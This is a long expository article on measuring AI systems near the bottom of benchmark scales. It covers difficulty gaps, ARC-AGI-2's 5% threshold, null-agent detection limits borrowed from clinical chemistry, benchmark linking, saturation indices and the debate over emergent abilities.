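- If the range is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee better detection than a test that ignores the data and announces a gain 5% of the time. This holds no matter how often the evaluator repeats the benchmark.
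- If the range is wider than the largest gap, the probability of detecting the gain approaches 100% as the number of repetitions grows.

The proof of the first result uses a model that improves only on difficulties inside the gap. Its success rate on every benchmark item stays the same, so its results follow the same distribution as before. The second result holds because any range of difficulties wider than the largest gap contains at least one item. If a model improves throughout such a range, its success rate on that item rises, and enough repetitions will reveal the change.

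The first result is mathematically sound, but its worst case can't occur under the one-parameter model that produced the difficulty estimates. In that model, an increase in ability raises the success rate at every difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a gap four logits wide, and an AI model's ability rises by one logit around the middle of the gap. Its success rate on items at either edge would rise by about 11 percentage points. If a gain stopped abruptly at the edges of the gap, the one-parameter model would be wrong, which would also cast doubt on where the gaps are. Real gains probably fall between these extremes, so a large gap is a reason for caution but doesn't show that a benchmark is failing to detect progress.

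Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, or a tenth of their difficulty range.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected largest gap if difficulties were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (competition maths) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.11 |
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.179 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.158 | 0.14 |
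| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software problems) | 50 | 0.149 | 0.09 |
| BBH-5 (logic puzzles) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| AIME26 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.119 | 0.14 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.113 | 0.10 |

The last column is the average largest gap for the same number of items, with difficulties drawn uniformly at random and rescaled in the same way. The largest gaps in the three AIME sets are close to what any 30-problem test would have, while those in HumanEval and BBH-5 are about five times larger than expected for their number of items. The estimates are noisy, with standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.041, so a largest gap of 0.113 isn't clearly above the 0.10 threshold.

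The gap below the easiest item matters most for a system near the floor. The theorem covers that gap, but the published figures can't include it because rescaling always sets the easiest item to 0. A benchmark's items could be evenly spaced in difficulty and still be too hard for every system tested. The two measures describe the spread of the items, so evaluators still need to check whether that spread overlaps with the abilities of the systems they want to compare.

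Rescaling also makes the scale depend heavily on the most extreme items, whose difficulties are the hardest to estimate. If all 12 models fail an item, its estimated difficulty depends partly on the prior and partly on the number of attempts. Sun and colleagues ran each model 32 times on AIME problems but only four times on HumanEval. The same unsolved item would get a higher difficulty after 32 failures per model than after four, which would move the top of the scale and shrink the gaps between the other items.

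### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also propose a method, BenchFill, that uses a language model to write new items for the largest gaps. For each gap it works as follows:

1. It sets the target difficulty at the midpoint of the gap and finds the four existing items closest to it.
2. The language model rewrites each of these into four new versions, using up to 16 nearby items and their difficulties as a guide.
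3. A second language model checks the reference answers, and the original test models attempt the items that pass.
4. The method estimates each new item's difficulty while holding the test models' abilities fixed, then adds the item to the pool for the next round.
5. It stops when an item is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three people check the chosen item before it goes into the benchmark.

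Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Inserting items at the exact midpoints would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The team also released expanded versions of four mathematics benchmarks, increasing AMC23 from 40 to 80 items and the AIME sets from 30 items to between 50 and 53.

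The chosen items were on average 0.005 from their target difficulties, but this figure is probably too optimistic. The method tests up to 128 candidates per gap and picks the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. Some of that closeness will be luck, and new runs or new models would probably place the items further from their targets. Smaller gaps also don't prove that the benchmark can now detect gains it missed before. That would require testing a model on both the old and new versions, before and after training.

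BenchFill can't easily extend a benchmark past its hardest or easiest item. It estimates the difficulty of new items by maximum likelihood without a prior, so an item that all the test models fail has no finite difficulty estimate. The same is true of an open-answer item that they all solve every time.

### Is one difficulty scale enough?

All these calculations assume that the same items are hard for every system, which doesn't hold when systems are good at different things. For example, a geometry problem can be easy for a model that is strong at geometry but hard for one that is strong at algebra, so no single difficulty describes it.

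Sun and colleagues measured how often a model with a higher overall score did worse on an individual item than a model with a lower one. This happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME24 and 25% on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME24 result fits a single difficulty scale well. Some of the GPQA reversals must be noise, since each model attempted each question only four times, but the difficulty of a GPQA question probably also depends more on which model is answering than the difficulty of an AIME24 question does.

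Sun and colleagues also compared the one-parameter model with more flexible ones. On a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, it did better than a version with a discrimination parameter on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. The four exceptions were all mathematics benchmarks, and they included three of the four with the largest gaps (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). The more flexible fits for these benchmarks had numerical problems, so the researchers kept the simpler model. This is reasonable, but it means some of the largest gaps come from benchmarks where the model's fit is most in doubt.

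Fits with two or three separate abilities had even worse numerical problems, with 28 of 30 failing a standard convergence check on the 15 smaller benchmarks. These failures don't mean that one ability is enough. Twelve models may be too few to estimate several abilities, and a fit can fail to converge simply because swapping two abilities leaves its predictions unchanged.

Dropping any one of the 12 models barely changed the difficulty estimates. Their average correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But this tests only small changes to the same group. The 12 models were well behind the strongest systems by the time the study came out in October 2026, and different items might be hard for a group of stronger models.

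### Averages that hide areas stuck at zero

Combining several subjects into one score can hide a floor effect in some of them. One example is GDPx, a benchmark of professional work for AI agents that SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks in 11 domains, including finance, law, biology and chip design. According to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, the overall score weights the domains equally and averages three attempts, and some domains use pass-or-fail grading while others award partial credit.

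At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the finance and legal tasks are so hard that "basically every model scores exactly 0". *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article about the launch, reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

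The same article makes the easy mistake of saying that Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks. Two of its 11 domain scores were zero, so the other nine must have averaged 14.7% to give an overall score of 12%. Another model could get the same overall score by scoring 44% in three domains and zero in the other eight. In either case, the overall score would not help someone choose a model for legal work.

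Averages can also hide progress. If law has about 19 tasks, a typical share, solving one of them on all three attempts would raise a model's overall score by only about half a percentage point. Readers could easily dismiss that as noise, even though no model had solved a legal task before.

The domain scores are also evidence against a single scale of ability, since different models led in different domains. Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI self-improvement, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering. But some of these differences have little to do with skill. Kan and colleagues attribute Carbon's lead in biology to weaker safety filters, and excluding the three domains where such filters sometimes block the work moves Astra from third place overall to first.

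Models that scored zero in law on GDPx can still have legal skill. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero, but Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* gives it 88.51% on LegalBench, an easier set of legal reasoning questions. Muse Wonder Full also scored zero, but OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports a 13.1% success rate for it on a test of 120 legal assignments, which gives credit only if an answer meets every requirement and makes no unsupported claims. That result may not conflict with its zero on GDPx, because a score of zero on about 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 15% on similar tasks.

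GDPx scores rose quickly. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% by November 26. They also published a second leaderboard that uses partial credit in law and finance "to get more signal" and leaves out the domains affected by safety filters. The main leaderboard still uses pass-or-fail grading in law and finance, and scores could have risen from 12.0% to 19.3% without any model solving a single legal task.

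## How designers set, state and extend the lower limit of a benchmark

Chollet and colleagues give ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark from the first section, an explicit lower limit of 5%. In their experience, a consistent signal appears only above that level. The seven systems they list scored between 0.9% and 3.0% in May 2025. By March 2026 the best score had reached 68.8%, and newer models have probably passed that.

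### Where the 5% comes from

These scores are based on 120 tasks, so 5% is six tasks. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 2.3% to 10.5%. It excludes zero, but so does the interval for a single success. If a system without the skill never solved any tasks, even one solved task would be evidence of skill, and there would be no reason to ignore scores of 1% or 3%.

Sampling noise gives better support for the rule when the aim is to compare systems. On 120 tasks, six successes is the smallest number that differs significantly from none. The scores of 0.9% and 3.0% correspond to about one task and four tasks, a gap that luck could easily produce. (A score of 3.0% is actually 3.6 tasks. Some tasks have more than one test grid, so partial credit may explain the fraction.)

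Chollet and colleagues instead attribute such scores to shortcuts, saying they probably come from crude heuristics or incidental pattern-matching. A system that solved 2.2% of such tasks by shortcuts alone would solve at least six out of 120 in 5% of runs, so the rule is about right if shortcuts solve around 2% of the tasks and too lenient if they solve 4%.

Icecuber, one of the seven systems, provides a rough check on the designers' threshold. It won the first ARC competition in 2020, when successful entries mostly searched through large numbers of candidate programs, and it scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A system with a true rate of 1.6% would solve five or more of 120 tasks in about 4% of runs, which suggests a threshold of five tasks, or 4.2%, close to the designers' figure. But Icecuber's true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.8%, and modern language models may use shortcuts that a program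 from 2020 did not have.

ARC-AGI-2's designers also tried to lower the effective floor. On the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the best entry in 2020 scored 20%, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry. Chollet and colleagues concluded that brute-force search might solve nearly half of the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-2 they wanted a wider range of useful scores, so they avoided tasks with near-trivial solutions and included a spread of harder ones. Icecuber's score fell from 17.0% on the old benchmark to 1.6% on the new one. These changes made more of the scale usable, but at launch every system still scored below the usable range.

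### What the human testing calibrates

ARC-AGI-2's scale was calibrated with unusually thorough human testing. Across 515 sessions, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62% of them. The designers kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts.

Measured human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets matches to within one percentage point, but the sets could still differ by several points in true difficulty. Between two and ten people attempted each task. If six people attempted each of 120 tasks, the average for a set would have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two sets would have a standard error of up to 2.5.

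The human results also provide little information about the bottom of the scale, because people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted in the final benchmark, far above the 5% threshold. Two sets that are equally hard for people may still differ in how many tasks a shortcut can solve. The designers would need to run the same weak programs on every set to check whether a 5% threshold means the same thing on each.

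Even if a single cutoff is set correctly, a score below it is poor evidence that a system lacks the skill, though a score above it may be good evidence of skill. A system with a true rate of exactly 5%, for example, would score below 5% in 44% of runs. Laboratory scientists deal with the same problem by setting separate limits for separate claims.

### Three limits from clinical chemistry

A blood test gives a small reading even when the sample contains none of the substance being measured. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* describes three detection limits that laboratories use to account for this.

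The *limit of blank* is the highest reading to expect from a sample with none of the substance. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays*, a guide to a test for living cells, recommends measuring 10 to 20 blanks, in this case samples without cells, and calculating

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks,

where SD is the standard deviation. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a blank will exceed this limit only 5% of the time.

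The *limit of detection* is the smallest amount that the test will usually tell apart from a blank. It requires repeated measurements of a sample with a small known amount of the substance:

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of the low sample.

A sample at this level will give a reading below the limit of blank only about 5% of the time.

The *limit of quantitation* is the smallest amount a test can measure with acceptable precision, and laboratories disagree about what is acceptable. *Robust and sensitive ELISA detection of total and activated PRKN* aims for imprecision below 10% in a protein test. *PrecivityAD2™ Blood Test* allows up to 20%. *Analytical Validation and Preliminary Clinical Evaluation of Plasma Carboxylesterase 1* starts from the mean of the blanks plus ten standard deviations, then checks the precision of samples near that level.

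### Null-agent runs as blanks

Designers can use the same procedure to set limits for a benchmark, with runs of a null agent in place of blank samples. The closest laboratory parallel is digital PCR, which divides a sample into many small partitions and counts the positive ones, much as a benchmark score counts solved items. *Nanoplate based digital PCR assay for effective quantification* sets its limit of blank from the number of positive partitions in 20 reactions with water instead of the target DNA.

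Suppose an evaluator runs a random agent 20 times on a benchmark of 120 tasks:

| Tasks solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The mean is 1.65 tasks and the standard deviation is 1.27, so the limit of blank is 1.65 + 1.645 × 1.27 = 3.7 tasks. By this rule a score of four would count as more than a blank, but the random agent solved four tasks in 10% of its runs. Small counts don't follow a normal distribution closely, so the formula sets the limit slightly too low.

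*Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* avoids this assumption by ranking the blank readings from lowest to highest and taking the one at position 0.95 × *N* + 0.5, where *N* is the number of blanks. For 20 runs that is position 19.5, halfway between the two highest results. Both are four tasks, so the limit of blank is four, or 3.3%, and a system has to solve at least five to exceed it.

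To estimate the limit of detection, the evaluator also needs to test a system with a little of the skill. Suppose a weak agent solves about nine tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 across runs. The limit of detection is then 4 + 1.645 × 2.8 = 8.6 tasks, or 7.2%. A system with a true rate of 5% would score at or below the limit of blank in 28% of runs.

The limit of quantitation depends on how precise the score needs to be. If every task has the same chance *p* of success, the standard deviation of the score as a share of the score itself is

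√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)),

where *n* is the number of tasks. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Limit | Tasks out of 120 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of blank, by rank | 4 | 3.3% |
| Limit of detection | 8.6 | 7.2% |
| Limit of quantitation, mean of blanks + 10 SD | 14.3 | 11.9% |
| Limit of quantitation, imprecision of 20% | 20.7 | 17.2% |
| Limit of quantitation, imprecision of 10% | 54.5 | 45.5% |

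An evaluator could say that a system scoring 8% on this benchmark has probably solved some tasks through skill. But it would be unwise to call it twice as good as a system scoring 4%, because neither score is precise enough. If the benchmark had 1,000 tasks, imprecision would fall to 20% at a score of 2.4% instead of 17.2%.

Treating null-agent runs as blanks borrows from chemistry and is not standard practice in AI evaluation. It requires repeated runs, which many benchmarks don't include. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench* and found that 14 neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported the uncertainty of their results.

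The weak point in borrowing the limit of blank from chemistry is the choice of blank. A chemist can prepare a sample that lacks only the substance of interest, but nobody can prepare a language model that lacks only the skill being tested. An agent that does nothing will often score zero on every run, which gives a limit of blank of zero. A real model without the skill might score higher, because it would still make plausible guesses and use shortcuts. The safest approach is to try several kinds of null agent, including a model given only part of the input, and use the highest limit.

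Every run uses the same 120 tasks, so these limits also leave out variation between items and can be too optimistic for new tasks of the same kind.

### Adding easier tasks

Designers can sometimes lower the point at which a benchmark stops working by adding easier tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, did this when measuring models' *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR included tasks that take people only seconds so that it could estimate time horizons for early models that would have failed anything longer.

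A made-up curve shows why this works. Suppose a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task, and that one model has a horizon of 10 seconds and another has one of 40 seconds.

| Length of task | Success rate, 10-second horizon | Success rate, 40-second horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 67% |
| 1 minute | 14% | 40% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 1.1% |

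On 100 one-hour tasks, the weaker model would score zero in 76% of runs and the stronger one in 33%, so one run of each would often fail to separate them. On 100 tasks of 20 seconds each, the difference between them would be obvious.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, added easier items to distinguish among low-scoring students. For example, these items can separate students who can find a fact in a short passage from those who cannot.

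Easier tasks extend the range only if they draw on the same ability as the harder ones. Tasks that take seconds may not, because they may need only one good decision, while tasks that take hours also need planning, memory and recovery from mistakes. The same time scale could therefore measure partly different abilities in an old model and a new one. The best test uses models in the middle of the range, which succeed on some short tasks and some long ones. If their results on the short tasks predict their results on the longer ones, the case for treating the scale as continuous is stronger.

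Designers also need some test-takers to attempt both the old items and the new ones. If weak systems took only the easy items and strong systems only the hard ones, the results would not show how much harder the hard items were.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The same principle makes it possible to extend the range without writing any new tasks. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results can put the two on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

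σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. They fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Suppose models X, Y and Z score 60%, 30% and 90% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Their capabilities are 0.41, −0.85 and 2.20. On a hard benchmark of 50 items, Z solves two and X and Y solve none. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, Z's score of 4% implies that the benchmark's difficulty is 5.4. The predicted scores for X and Y are then 0.7% and 0.2%, and both would score zero about 64% of the time. The hard benchmark can't separate X from Y, but the easy one shows that X is well ahead.

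Linking is attractive near the floor mainly because it can rank models that both score zero on a hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, despite a substantial difference in capability. Linking ranks such models almost entirely by their scores on other benchmarks, and it assumes that one number describes a model's capability. If the model with the lower scores on those benchmarks happened to be unusually good at the skill the hard benchmark tests, linking would still rank it lower.

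Ho and colleagues find signs of such differences. Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. BenchMIRT, a related method from the research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities at once from the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Estimating abilities separately may describe a model more accurately, but if a model fails every question that tests one ability, its results still don't set a lower limit for that ability.

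Linking also depends on overlap between benchmarks in the models they test. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and report that changing this rule made little difference to the results. An old model and a new one may still have no benchmark in common, in which case they can only be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks. If each of four links in the chain adds an independent error of 0.1 units, the total error will be about 0.2 units.

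### How linking handles scores near zero

Scores near zero are the weakest part of the method, because they leave the difficulty of a hard benchmark uncertain. In the example, Z's score of 4% fits a difficulty of 5.4 with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3.8 with a slope of 2 equally well. Only models with higher scores could show which is right. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the dates at which a leading model would be expected to score 50% are almost three years apart under the two difficulties.

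Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because these benchmarks have few high scores and so most of their data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. A very high estimated difficulty for a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark will last.

The fitting method also gives little weight to differences near the floor, because it minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Predicting 1% when the actual score is 0.1% adds less than a hundredth as much to the total as predicting 60% when the actual score is 50%, even though the first prediction is ten times too high. This protects the scale from noisy scores near zero, but it also discards information when a low score is precise because it comes from a very large benchmark.

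Chance scores also complicate the method, because the curve runs from 0% to 100% but, as Ho and colleagues note, random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option benchmark. Without a correction for chance, the method would overestimate the capability of a model that guesses at random, placing it only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty when the slope is 1.

To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that the two datasets share and tested it on the rest:

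time horizon = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58).

In the test, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. If the formula's result is in minutes, it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and a model with a capability of 0 about 0.6 seconds. That last value is shorter than almost any task a person could be timed on, so the formula's results at the bottom of the scale are extrapolated rather than calibrated.

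### What BetterBench asks designers to state

Users can take a lower limit into account only if the designers publish it. Two of the 46 criteria in BetterBench cover the bottom of the scale. One is whether the designers state the floor and ceiling of a benchmark's metrics, and the other is whether they state the score from random performance.

Reuel and colleagues give a benchmark 15 points if it states the floor and ceiling for all its metrics, 10 if it states them for some, 5 if they appear only in a results figure, and none if it leaves them out. Across all 14 design criteria, the 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 points out of 15, but this average doesn't show how many met the criterion on floors and ceilings. The project's website, BetterBench, lists the scores for each benchmark and criterion.

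The criterion is also easy to meet. Reuel and colleagues applied their checklist to BetterBench itself and marked this item as satisfied because the paper states the highest possible score, 15, and the nominal floor, 0. A benchmark could get full marks on this criterion for stating that scores run from 0% to 100%, even if an agent that does nothing scores 38%. The criterion on random performance would help on a multiple-choice test, but it would not reveal shortcuts or grading errors.

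The criterion may require so little because its stated aims mainly concern the ceiling. These are to let users see whether a benchmark still has room for progress and to help designers know when to retire it. A more useful statement about the floor would give the scores of several null agents, the number of runs, and the lowest score that the designers are willing to interpret. ARC-AGI-2 gives this lowest score, with a brief reason.

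### Turning the definition of saturation upside down

Researchers have done more to define when a benchmark is too easy than when it is too hard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are alike but not close to that maximum, it calls the benchmark *stagnated*. By analogy, a benchmark would be at its floor for a group of models when their scores are statistically alike and close to the effective floor.

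To measure the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best *s*₅. They divide the gap by its standard error to get *R*, and the saturation index is

exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means the top models are hard to tell apart. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 reached at least 0.7.

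Scores on the two ARC-AGI benchmarks can test whether the index also works near the floor. Among the systems that Chollet and colleagues list, the top five scores on ARC-AGI-1 range from 23.3% to 56.0%, which gives an index of 0.08. The top five on ARC-AGI-2 range from 1.6% to 3.0%, which gives an index of 0.95. The index therefore correctly identifies ARC-AGI-2 as the benchmark whose scores are too close to compare.

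However, it works badly as a strict test near the floor. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark with *n* items had only √*n*, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results, so a benchmark of 120 items is treated like one with 11. A model that solves 31 of 120 items is then statistically indistinguishable from one that solves none. With the real number of items, the test is too lenient. Four successes count as significantly different from none, although Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12.

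Akhtar and colleagues found a similar effect in their own data. When they switched from √*n* to *n*, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has reached a limit.

The second condition is also hard to apply at the ceiling. Wrong answer keys can make a perfect score impossible, and nobody knows the exact maximum. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the highest observed score as a stand-in for it, so a tight group of top models always counts as close to the ceiling, however low its scores are. They accept that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

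Evaluators can estimate a benchmark's floor by running null agents, but they can't find its ceiling the same way because they have no perfect agent to run. This suggests a usable criterion: a benchmark is at its floor for a group of models if none of them scores above the limit of blank and an exact test, corrected for multiple comparisons, finds no significant difference between any two of them. If the models don't differ significantly but score above that limit, they have probably shown some skill, and the benchmark needs more items near their level. If two models differ significantly but both score below the limit, the difference may come from guessing habits or answer format rather than skill.

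By this criterion, ARC-AGI-2 was probably at its floor in May 2025. The highest and lowest of the seven scores do not differ significantly, and with Icecuber as a rough blank, none of the other six systems reached the threshold of five tasks. This result applies only to those systems at that time. Akhtar and colleagues note that a benchmark on which models cluster at low scores can become informative again after a major advance. ARC-AGI-2 had done so less than a year later.

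## Benchmarks on small and partly trained models

Developers of large language models can rarely afford to train one twice, so they test their choices on much smaller models first. To choose between two training datasets, for example, a developer might train a small model on each, then train the large model on the dataset that produced the better small one. Developers also test a large model during training, using saved copies called *checkpoints*. Small models and early checkpoints often score close to chance on benchmarks designed for finished models.

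Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values, or *seeds*. After 210 billion tokens (pieces of text), the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, and 4.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so if a developer used it to compare two datasets at that stage, any difference in scores would mostly reflect chance.

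Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how often such comparisons go wrong. For every pair of 25 training datasets, they checked whether small models of several sizes ranked the two in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters did. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*, which would be 50% by chance. For models with 150 million parameters, decision accuracy was 93% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but 46% on the maths benchmark GSM8K and 51% on Minerva MATH, which has harder problems. The larger models probably scored near the floor on the maths too, so noise in their ranking may explain some of the disagreement.

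### The dispute over sudden abilities

Low scores on small models matter more because scores don't always rise predictably with size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

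One of their cases shows how a score at chance can mislead developers. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

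Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady progress on each digit looks like a sudden leap, as with the 20-step tasks discussed earlier. Small test sets add to the effect, because a model with a low but real success rate will often score zero. They tested the argument in three ways:

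- They gave GPT-3 models two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an output into the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.
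- They examined published results on the full BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had identified by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under a continuous metric called the Brier score.
- They created jumps where none had existed. The error of a network that reconstructs images falls smoothly as the network grows, but the number of images with an error below a fixed cutoff can shoot up.

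The image experiment shows that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps arose this way. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. The smooth arithmetic curves come from only four model sizes, and the largest model was 26 times bigger than the next largest.

A model can also improve its edit distance by learning how long the answer should be, without learning to add. If the right answer has four digits, a model that writes eight digits is at least four edits away. A model that writes four random digits is at most 3.6 edits away on average, because each digit has a one in ten chance of being right.

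The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models became better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that strict scoring is at best part of the explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks that have no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

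### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which it finds jumps even under more forgiving metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-bench for jumps, which is the range of a set of results divided by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models, from smallest to largest, score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but 8.5 is far below 100, the survey's example of a cutoff.

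Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared benchmark performance with *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They tested checkpoints of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models stayed near the level of random guessing until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually.

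Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score to see whether the metric had caused the bend. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The bend remained under both metrics. They don't report the same check for GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could still explain some of the flat stretch.

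Their results also raise a problem with using the Brier score as evidence of smooth progress. The score was already improving before the bend, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. A model that puts 70% on a randomly chosen option and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, although it is still no better at identifying the correct answer. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have come from models spreading their probability more evenly.

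Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition that differ only in their random seeds. Their results fall into separate clusters even on a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of an answer. If 20% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 80% learn it at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The developer would probably conclude that the skill had appeared suddenly, even though the chance of learning it could have risen smoothly between the two sizes.

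*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in miniature models, which suggests that such changes don't require a large model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a sensible standard by which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, data subsets and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it. Few of the jumps reported in 2022 have passed all these tests, but the results of Du and colleagues make it unlikely that strict metrics explain every one of them.

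### Measuring the probability of the right answer

Whatever the cause of the jumps, developers need a measure that changes while accuracy stays flat. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so an evaluator can record the probability of the right answer even if the model would never choose it. But wrong answers may be gaining probability at the same time. The numbers below are a made-up example for a question about the capital of Australia.

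| Answer | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.5% | 20% |
| Sydney | 0.8% | 40% |
| Melbourne | 0.5% | 14% |
| Perth | 0.2% | 6% |
| Anything else | 98% | 20% |

The probability of the right answer has risen 40-fold, but the model still gives Sydney a higher probability. It has learned that the answer should be an Australian city, but not which one. Canberra's share of the probability given to the four options is still 25%. If the option with the highest probability is right on a quarter of such questions, the model's accuracy will also remain at 25%.

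Reporting the right answer's share alongside its raw probability separates these two kinds of progress. A rise in raw probability alone can still help a developer tell whether a model is learning anything from its data, but it is weak evidence that the model will soon answer correctly.

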